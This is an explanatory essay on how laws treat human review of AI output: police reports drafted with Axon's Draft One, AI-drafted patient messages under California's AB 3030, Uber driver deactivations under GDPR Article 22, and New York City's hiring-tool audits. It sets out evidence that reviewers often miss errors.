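While the bill was before the legislature, its supporters disagreed about whether it would require any change to Draft One. The public defenders, who sponsored the bill, said the software could already do everything the bill required and police would only need to adjust its settings. EFF, which also supported the bill, said Draft One could not comply because it did not keep the first draft.

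EFF was right about the draft, because no setting could recover text that the product deliberately discarded. The public defenders were largely right about the other three requirements, since Draft One already had an optional notice, a signed statement that departments could reword, and a log of who had used which recording. Senator Jesse Arreguín, the bill's author, had made a narrower claim than the public defenders. He listed the notice, the audit trail and the saving of audio and video as existing features, but not the saving of the draft.

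After the governor signed the bill, EFF said that Axon could change the product, officers could save each draft themselves, or police departments could stop using it. A department that kept using the product could have complied without waiting for Axon, but only if every officer remembered to save a copy of each draft before editing it.

Axon's 2026 guides describe a new feature, planned for December 2025, that stores the original draft and lets authorised staff download it. Axon says it built the feature to support new legislation. The stored version is the draft the officer saw before editing, minus the planted errors. New log entries record when someone downloads or deletes a draft or changes the storage settings.

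The feature is off by default because, according to Axon, departments should update their policies before the software starts keeping drafts automatically. This is reasonable for a department in a state without such a law, but in California the default does not comply.

Californian departments also need to check a second setting, which deletes a draft once the department has deleted the recordings it was based on. The law requires departments to keep the draft for as long as the report. If a department keeps recordings for three years and reports for ten, this setting would delete the draft seven years too soon. Axon warns departments about this and advises them to leave automatic deletion off if they keep reports longer than recordings. Axon's own records system also completely deletes the original drafts when staff redact a narrative while sealing part of a case, unless someone has downloaded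 them first.

Even when the first draft is saved, it can be unclear whether the AI invented a detail or the officer supplied it. Draft One does not keep the notes that an officer types or dictates before generating the text, although the log records that the officer provided some. If the draft states that a suspect smelled of alcohol and nobody mentions it in the recording, either could have happened. The law defines the first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but some of the facts in it can come from the officer. In May 2026 Axon added suggestions based on each transcript, which made officers more likely to provide such notes.

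### Does it save time?

Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way for officers to spend less time on paperwork. It has advertised that the product could halve report-writing time, and its chief executive has said it could free up a quarter of an officer's time.

The best test so far did not support this. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues ran a randomised trial covering 85 officers and 755 reports at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, published as *No man's hand* (2024). They used time stamps to compare how long officers with and without Draft One took between starting a report and filing it, and found no significant difference. Time stamps are a rough measure, because an officer may start a report, answer a call and finish it later. The trial could therefore have missed a small saving, but it should have detected anything close to a halving.

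Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion after a three-month trial and decided not to keep the software. They had hoped to save significant time, but officers needed time to review the drafts and add what the camera's microphone could not pick up. This is weaker evidence than the Manchester trial because the department was judging its own experience, but the time spent on review and additions could plausibly explain the Manchester result.

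Some officers report large time savings. The Heber City sergeant reported saving six to eight hours a week. Draft One has also changed since the Manchester trial, and newer models may produce drafts that need less correction. But the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, wrote that no independent evaluation supported vendors' claims to police departments.

These results make the sign-off hard to judge. The more carefully officers check a report against the recording, the less time they save, so a department that reports a large saving may have excellent drafts or officers who sign without reading. Officers also have a reason to hurry the review if their chief bought the software to save time and judges it by the hours saved.

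### Does review make the reports accurate?

There is less evidence on quality than on time. Axon ran its own blinded comparison of report narratives, in which readers did not know whether an officer had written a narrative alone or with Draft One. The company reported that the AI-assisted narratives did at least as well as the others. Blinding is a strength because readers who knew which reports involved AI might have marked them down. But a clear, neutral narrative can still be wrong, and readers have to compare it with the recording to find out. Comparing finished narratives also cannot show how much of their quality came from the AI's draft and how much from the officer's review.

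Some prosecutors have acted without waiting for better evidence. EFF reported that the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses police narratives written with AI, though it hopes to rely on them soon.

Stored drafts allow a better test of officers' review. Suppose a department picks 200 reports at random and has independent reviewers compare each recording with both the first draft and the signed report. If they find 100 factual errors in the drafts and 20 of them remain in the signed reports, the officers' review has removed 80% of the errors. If 90 remain, the review has added very little. Without the drafts, the reviewers could count only the errors in the signed reports, and they could not tell whether a low number came from careful officers or good software. A department that wanted to relax its review would then be unable to estimate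 how many more errors would get through.

Counting the changes between drafts and final reports is quicker but can mislead. An officer who changes nothing may have read an accurate draft carefully, while another may rewrite the style and leave in a false statement. As with the invoice approvals, log times could reveal the worst cases, such as an officer who signs 30 seconds after requesting a 700-word draft. A long gap is much weaker evidence of how carefully the officer read the draft, because the officer may have been answering another call.

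Planted errors could also be used to measure how carefully officers read the drafts if the errors were more plausible. A department could insert a wrong street name or attribute a remark to the wrong person, then record how often officers tried to submit the report without correcting it. The software already blocks submission while planted errors remain, which could keep these errors out of the official record too. Axon would also need to block officers from copying part of a report that still contains them, or a false street name could end up in a real case.

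## AI-drafted messages to patients: a doctor's review in place of a notice

California requires police to label an AI-written report and have an officer sign it, but for messages from a doctor's office it accepts a review instead of a label. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them so, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. Patients who receive a reviewed message therefore depend on the reviewer to catch any mistakes, and doctors in a simulation missed most of the errors that researchers had planted.

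### From the patient's question to the Send button

Many patients now write to their doctors through an online portal. AJMC (2026) reported on a study of about 8 billion patient encounters in which portal messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, while office visits rose by 17%. Answering the messages is largely unpaid work. Epic, which makes health-record software, began offering AI-written draft replies in 2023 to reduce this work. More than 100 health systems have used generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

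*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at Stanford. One AI model classified each incoming message as general, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then drafted a reply based on the message, a few details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. The system skipped messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

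The clinician saw the patient's message and the draft, and chose between two buttons, "Start with draft" and "Start blank reply". Those who started with the draft could edit it or send it unchanged. The University of California San Diego used the same two buttons. Drafts there usually appeared within a minute, and if one took more than four minutes, the doctor saw the message without it.

Some doctors changed the drafts substantially. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) shows several drafts from San Diego beside the replies doctors sent. In one exchange, the draft offered to write a prescription for a new dose and promised to add a vaccination to the patient's chart. The doctor kept the pleasantries but questioned the dose, which was fairly high, and asked what the patient thought about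 the risk of side effects. The doctor also replaced the promise with an offer to update the chart at the next visit.

Health organisations say the tools are meant to work this way. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition of them states that health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility". According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed person may practise medicine in the state, and AI may not diagnose or treat anyone. Doctors may use AI, but they must still show the skill and care of a reasonably careful colleague. These rules make it fairly clear that doctors are responsible for bad messages, but they do not make doctors more likely to notice the errors.

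### What AB 3030 requires

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2025. It applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's health. It does not cover messages about appointments, bills or other administrative matters.

A message covered by the law must include a notice that generative AI produced it and instructions for reaching a person. The notice goes at the beginning of a letter or email and stays on the screen throughout an online chat. In a phone call, the patient hears it at the start and the end. Licensed health facilities and clinics that break the rules face enforcement under the state's existing licensing law, while doctors answer to their medical board.

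A single sentence in the law exempts messages that a provider has "read and reviewed." Legislators added it in the summer of 2024 (Medical Board of California, 2024). The law does not define the phrase, set a minimum time for the review or require the reviewer to open the patient's record. Any licensed or certified provider can do the review, including a nurse or pharmacist who has never met the patient. Unlike California's police, the clinic does not have to save the first draft. It is therefore unclear whether a quick glance before pressing Send counts as a review. Similar doubts have arisen over decisions about Uber drivers and job applicants.

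Some kind of exemption is reasonable because it rewards clinics for having a professional read each message, which requiring the notice in every case would not do. A notice saying that AI generated a message would also be misleading if the doctor had rewritten most of it.

But a notice can help even when nobody at the clinic has spotted a mistake, because it gives patients a reason to be careful and tells them how to reach a person, whereas a review helps only if the reviewer spots the mistake. The exemption for reviewed messages also removes the duty to include contact instructions, though patients using a portal can usually write back. Replacing the notice with a review makes sense if reviewers catch most of the errors that could hurt someone.

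### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area and asked them to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to common patient questions. Four replies contained serious errors:

- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
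- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Medical Economics reported that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed the problem with the reply about the child. One doctor caught and corrected all four errors.

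These figures also imply that at least a fifth of the doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in it. Counting edits is therefore a poor measure of careful review, as it is for police reports. Edits often have more to do with tone than with accuracy. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of how doctors revise AI-generated answers, one participant said the answers needed only minimal changes but still reworded them "to sound more natural for the patient".

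In a survey after the simulation, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. All but one had just sent at least one faulty reply, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Biro and colleagues suggested that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, which fits the research on automation bias.

The simulation was small, and the patients were fictitious. A doctor who knows a patient might spot a wrong medicine name at once and take more care when a real child could be in danger. Medical Economics reports no comparison with doctors who answered the same messages unaided, some of whom might also have missed the blood clot. On the other hand, the participants had only 18 drafts to read and did not have to fit them between appointments. Attention tends to decline over a long series of approvals, a problem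 developers of coding agents have also faced.

It is unclear how often real drafts contain errors this serious. TechTarget reports that in an earlier test of GPT-4 on 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts would have posed a safety risk if sent unedited. The studies reviewed in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* generally found no major harmful errors but did find occasional inaccuracies. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a test with four faulty drafts in 18 may still be useful because reviewers tend to become less watchful as errors become rarer.

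### What clinicians do with real drafts

Clinicians in real clinics reject most drafts without editing them. In a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023, 162 clinicians used, on average, 20% of the drafts available to them. Use ranged from about 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among primary care pharmacists.

A later study in New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), found almost the same rate of use. It followed 75 health professionals who received more than 55,000 messages from October 2023 to August 2024, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Changing the AI's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, which gave staff more to read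 for no benefit.

These low rates are mildly reassuring because they show that clinicians do not accept whatever the software offers. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that drafts in real-world pilots almost always needed editing before a clinician could send them. But Garcia and colleagues counted a draft as used as soon as the clinician clicked "Start with draft", so their 20% does not measure what clinicians did with the draft afterward. A clinician may discard four poor drafts and then send a fifth that reads well but is wrong. The simulation tested that kind of mistake more directly. Figures on how many live drafts go out unchanged are hard to find.

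The time doctors spend on messages also gives some indication of whether they review the drafts. In San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues compared 52 doctors who received drafts with 70 who did not, and compared the first group's work before and after the drafts arrived. Access to drafts increased reading time by about 22% and made replies about 18% longer, but did not significantly change writing time. For the doctors who got the drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, which suggests they at least looked at the drafts. However, the researchers stopped measuring reading time when a doctor clicked to begin a reply, so any checking after that counted as writing.

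The Stanford pilot did not save time either, but clinicians reported less mental strain and exhaustion afterwards. Fewer than half of them completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group. Any real relief would be a clear benefit if it came from typing less, but thinking less about the patient would undermine the review.

All of these times and clicks came from logs that the health-record software already keeps, so a hospital can see when someone opened a message, whether they started with the draft and when they sent the reply. AB 3030 does not require hospitals to keep these logs for any particular period, check them for hasty approvals or show them to patients.

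### What patients make of a notice

One argument against telling patients that AI drafted a reply is that they may value it less. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Duke University's health system in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. In late 2023, they surveyed a panel made up almost entirely of current and former patients, and 1,455 people responded. Each survey showed a patient's question about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan, followed by a reply that either a human or an AI had written. Some replies had a label naming a human or an AI as the author, and others had no label. The researchers assigned these versions at random and made some of the labels false, so they could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

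Participants preferred the AI-written text, rating it 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt on a five-point scale. But whoever had actually written the reply, labeling it as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 points compared with no label. With the AI label, 78% of participants were satisfied, compared with 81% with no label and 82% with the human label. The effect did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the question.

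A loss of three percentage points is small enough to accept for the sake of telling patients the truth. Cavalier and colleagues concluded that health systems should disclose AI use in simple terms, arguing that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from and that hiding it would worsen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. The participants were older and better educated than the rest of the panel and judged invented questions, so the loss could be larger or smaller among people worried about their own test results.

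Satisfaction is also an incomplete measure of a notice's effects. If a parent receives the reply that mistakes diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, a notice that makes them slightly less satisfied might also lead them to phone the clinic. The Duke experiment did not test this, and other research on AI labels suggests that people do not always act on them, so the benefit is uncertain.

The better argument for not telling patients about the AI is that a doctor who has carefully checked a message has made it their own. Doctors have long used templates without telling patients, and few people would call that dishonest. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant difference between a human label and no label, which may mean that patients assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise. They would be wrong about who chose the words, but still right that the doctor considered their problem,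 unless the doctor only glanced at the draft. A clinic that relies on this argument therefore needs to know how carefully its doctors review drafts, and the simulation gives little reason to assume that they do so carefully.

Clinics can use both a notice and a review. San Diego's system added a line by default saying that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" it. That line would be false if the doctor had sent the draft unchanged. The software could avoid this by changing the wording depending on whether the doctor had edited the draft.

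Duke's participants also ranked five possible notices. The most popular, which 33% put first, was the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Cavalier and colleagues said that Duke was adopting it. The notice is easy to read, but it gives the doctor most of the credit for a message that software may have written almost entirely. It would probably not satisfy AB 3030 on an unreviewed message because it does not mention generative AI.

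### Better drafts or better reviews

Most of the design changes that researchers have tested are meant to improve the draft. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), by a team at Dartmouth, compared AI drafts with the replies clinicians had sent. It points out that when the two differ, either the clinician must edit more or the patient receives a poor answer. The team developed a way to adapt AI models to the task and tested it on six commercial models. The new drafts came closer to doctors' standards of precision and information quality, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Doctors working with the team estimated that drafts saved about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but longer drafts could contain inaccurate information. The analysis covered more than 146,000 portal conversations, according to Patient Care Online's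 *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), but they came from one health system, and the team did not time clinicians at work.

Draft quality also depends heavily on the system. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing the source of each reply. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for two systems managed by the hospital. The clinicians also expected drafts from the hospital's systems to need much less editing.

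Better drafts should make patients safer, but they may also weaken the review. Suppose 60 drafts in every 1,000 contain a serious error and doctors miss two-thirds of them, so 40 reach patients. A better model then reduces the faulty drafts to 20, but doctors come to trust it and miss 90% of the errors. Now 18 reach patients, less than half as many as before. But doctors catch only two errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 20, so the review that excuses the clinic from giving a notice now gives patients very little protection. These numbers are invented, and a real clinic would have to measure its own.

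Fewer studies have tried to help the reviewer. Software could highlight the claims it rates as least certain, but tests of this on doctors answering patients are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from *Editing with AI*, in which doctors could tell the AI how to revise an answer and then see its changes highlighted. The AI failed to follow their instructions exactly in five instances, and doctors said the highlighting helped them catch such errors quickly. But because it marks only changes, it would not draw attention to a false statement already in the original draft.

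Highlighting would also do little about omissions, because there is no text to mark. Two of the most dangerous drafts in the simulation failed to mention an emergency. Ordinary drafts often leave out questions too. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed 139 draft replies to general medical messages and found that 37% had shortcomings in gathering information, such as not asking a suitable follow-up question.

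A second AI system could look for omissions in the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a checker that compares each draft with a detailed list of error types and retrieves relevant local material to help it judge. With that material, the checker found more of the real errors and raised fewer false alarms than without it. Clinicians who see too many false alarms will start to ignore the warnings. The researchers still found omissions hard to deal with, because spotting one requires thinking beyond the patient's question. They evaluated the checker's accuracy, but not how doctors would respond to its warnings.

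Researchers could answer that by repeating Biro's simulation with doctors randomly assigned to a plain draft, a draft with warnings or a blank page, and counting the dangerous replies from each group. The blank-page group would also show how many of the errors doctors would have made without AI.

### Who pays when the review fails

A promise that the clinician stays responsible can also help the software company or hospital avoid responsibility. If a patient sues over a harmful message, either could argue that the doctor should have caught the error. The April 2026 version of a California bill, AB 2575, would stop companies and hospitals that developed or deployed a clinical decision tool from avoiding liability by claiming that a health worker's failure to override it broke the link between the tool and the harm. They could still present other evidence about how much of the fault was the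 worker's. Employers could not punish staff solely for overriding the tool or relying on it.

Unions, including nurses' unions, supported the bill. Hospitals and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed it, and a coalition warned in a letter of "perverse liability incentives" and unworkable disclosure requirements. A second bill, AB 1979, would require professionals to use independent judgement when they approve a clinical decision based on such a tool, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). AB 1979 would not restrict AI for communication that involves no professional judgement, so it is more likely to affect a draft that recommends an X-ray than one that confirms test results have arrived.

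The legislature passed both bills in 2026, according to the union National Nurses United. On 30 September the governor signed a package of AI laws, including protections for clinicians' professional judgement when they use AI in patient care, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

The opponents are right that fear of lawsuits could keep useful tools out of clinics. But a hospital is much better placed than a doctor to discover that its doctors are missing two errors in three. The hospital chooses the software, sets the workload and holds the logs, while a doctor with a full inbox sees only one draft at a time. The hospital also has more reason to look for missed errors if it shares liability for them.

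## Human review as a legal exemption: Uber's drivers and New York's hiring tools

A clinic in California can leave out the AI notice if a professional has reviewed the message. European data protection law has a similar exemption for more serious decisions, such as refusing a loan or cutting off a worker's income. Strict rules apply when software decides alone, but most of them do not apply when a person takes part. An organisation that wants to avoid the rules therefore has a reason to add a reviewer, even one who never changes a result.

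### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) splits this into four conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on the processing, the processing must be automated, and the effects must be serious. An employer can't make a dismissal less serious, but it can easily cast doubt on "solely" by adding an employee who clicks "confirm".

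If all four conditions hold, the organisation may make the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

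*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that much automated decision-making only supplements human judgement and so appears to escape the ban. The EU's previous data protection law had a similar rule that hardly anyone applied. European regulators tried to prevent a repeat in guidance they finalised in 2018. Under this guidance, human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

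### Four drivers and a risk team in Kraków

The best-known test of that guidance came from four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, only one of the messages they received gave any details of the alleged conduct. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

Uber replied that software called ERAF first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that members of its risk team in Kraków then investigated each signal. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output, and Uber deactivated an account only if two team members agreed. On paper, this is a stronger sign-off than the one on an AI-drafted police report, which needs only one officer's name.

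In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that the human review Uber described was "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court did not test whether the reviewers did what Uber described. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's explanation, according to EU Law Analysis (2021).

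The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did want evidence, and on 4 April 2023 it ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reported that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court did not consider the reviews "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

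The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible. The interview gave the reviewer a chance to learn something the software didn't know, and it left evidence that a court could consider. But an interview can also be a formality, and this one doesn't prove that Uber reached the right answer.

Losing on Article 22 also weakened the fourth driver's claim to an explanation. The court held that the right to information about an algorithm's logic covers only fully automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticised this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had read the right more broadly in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer escapes both the ban on fully automated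 decisions and the duty to explain its software.

The other three drivers won access to information about the decisions. Uber had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court found that these concerns did not justify withholding everything. In October 2023 Uber incurred a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

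### What a real review requires

The 2018 guidance, the Uber ruling and later British guidance together suggest five conditions for a review that counts:

- The reviewer can change the result before it takes effect.
- The reviewer understands what the software measures and where it tends to go wrong.
- The reviewer can see facts beyond the software's output, ideally including the affected person's own account.
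- The workload leaves time to consider those facts.
- The organisation can prove that all this happened in the case under dispute.

Time is the least developed of these, since neither the ruling nor the 2018 guidance sets a minimum. A sensible minimum would depend on the decision, but a reviewer with 300 fraud flags to clear in a day has less than two minutes for each, which is too little time to phone the driver.

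Proof mattered most in the Uber case, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "almost impossible" for outsiders to prove that a human really made a decision. The organisation is much better placed to prove this, since its software can record which documents a reviewer opened, whom they contacted and why they agreed.

The share of flags that reviewers reject is also useful, but means little on its own. Suppose Uber's team reviewed 1,000 flags and cleared 20 drivers. The team caught every error if the software had wrongly flagged only those 20, but missed 130 if it had wrongly flagged 150. As with police reports, an independent recheck of a random sample would distinguish these cases.

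In December 2023 the EU's highest court made token review riskier in another way. The case concerned credit scores that the German agency Schufa supplies to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a loan. Having a bank employee sign the refusal does not necessarily change that. Even if reviewers have full authority to overrule a score, Article 22 may still apply to the organisation if they almost always follow it.

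### An €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different set of deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. France's data protection authority, CNIL, had received the original complaint, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

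Uber has appealed. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also says the fine concerns policies it dropped years ago (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m*). The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

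If the €825 million fine survives the appeal, it will give companies a strong financial incentive to employ human reviewers. A company could employ 200 of them at €50,000 each for €10 million a year, so the fine would cover more than 80 years of review. Companies will have less incentive to employ good reviewers, because this case concerned decisions that nobody had reviewed at all. The regulator's deputy chair said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", and a glance would meet that standard. The authority's stricter draft guidance from 2025 says reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

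A company can't realistically add a human reviewer to some decisions, such as how much to pay a driver for a trip while the passenger is waiting. According to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation called WIE International has brought a class action arguing that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay for each trip and chooses which driver gets it. If the foundation wins, Uber will need one of Article 22's exceptions or a different way of setting pay.

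### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

Whether New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies also depends on how much a person contributes to the decision. The law covers software that uses techniques such as machine learning to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion, but only if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Before using such a tool, a covered employer must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

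The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds. Small changes in the hiring process can therefore affect whether the law applies.

| How the employer uses the tool's score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| It rejects everyone below a cut-off and considers nothing else | Yes |
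| The score counts for 40%, the interview for 30% and experience for 30% | Yes |
| The score, the interview and experience count for a third each | No |
| The score can overrule a recruiter's recommendation | Yes |
| A recruiter sees the score and weighs it as they like | Only if it in fact counts for most, which is hard to check |

The last row probably describes many employers. A recruiter may nearly always follow the score and still sincerely say that it was one consideration among several. Unlike Uber in the appeal court, the employer does not have to convince anyone of this before skipping the audit.

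The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Auditors also have much freedom. They may exclude some historical data if they disclose the exclusion, and they can decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data and the range of demographic groups among the weak points. Their company sells auditing software, so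 they have an interest in stricter audits, but they also collected and analysed audits done under the law.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers to test what a job applicant could find out. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices about the use of a hiring tool.

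The study does not establish how many of the roughly 95% of employers without an audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a covered tool, might use one but have concluded that its recruiters still exercise enough discretion to be exempt, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to say so or explain why. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance". A missing notice is even harder to interpret than a missing audit, since employers may also notify candidates by post or email.

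The published audits may make the tools look fairer than they are, for the same reason. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer that gets a bad result could also decide that the law does not cover its tool, or change how recruiters use the score, and publish nothing.

The city agency that enforces the law had more power than the students but did not achieve much more. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the agency had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors also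 had to work with the law's uncertain scope, so these instances may not all be violations.

The agency struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reproduced by 100percentbronx (2025). Complaints were unlikely to reveal these employers, since applicants who have received no notice rarely know there is anything to complain about. Timko and Schmidt wrote in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. It would be more useful to require every employer that uses a scoring tool to file a short statement saying so. Employers that claim an exemption would also have to file and give their reasons, so the agency would at least know whose claims to check.

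### Britain and the EU reconsider the rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act puts into statute the test that regulators had developed in guidance, and it allows the government to define the test further by regulation.

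The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The ban now applies mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation can fully automate other significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

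This should weaken the incentive to hire a token reviewer, because an organisation gains less by claiming that a person decided. Some incentive remains, since the safeguards still apply only when human involvement is insufficient. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that critics expect the new rules to encourage token involvement.

Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, tries to prevent this. Reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and someone who designed the system does not count as a reviewer because they acted before any real decision arose, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations already apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

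In hiring, the timing of human review matters. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* gives CV screening as a textbook case of automated decision-making. Even if a manager interviews every candidate before making an offer, the manager meets only those the software let through, and no one has reviewed the decision to reject the rest.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have turned the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It also stated that an organisation could rely on software alone even if a human could have made the decision. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected to losing a prohibition that had only limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of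 the first draft* (2026).

### Can a human check make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government use of algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others emphasize officials' freedom to override the algorithm, and the strictest require human input to be meaningful.

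Green cites research suggesting that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They sometimes overrule an algorithm when it is right, and they tend to defer to it when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. Researchers have since tested this kind of deference with AI agents too. Green also argues that an ineffective check is worse than useless, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. An agency that could not defend letting software decide who gets welfare benefits can defend using it to "assist" a caseworker, even if the caseworker nearly always agrees with it.

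The second step depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. If the agency would have bought the software anyway, even a poor reviewer may catch a few errors and do little harm. If the promise of a human reviewer won over the public or the legislature, the rule has helped to put a bad system into use. The second case is more likely for tools that affect benefits or prison sentences, which attract public controversy, than for a company's internal fraud software, which few outsiders hear about.

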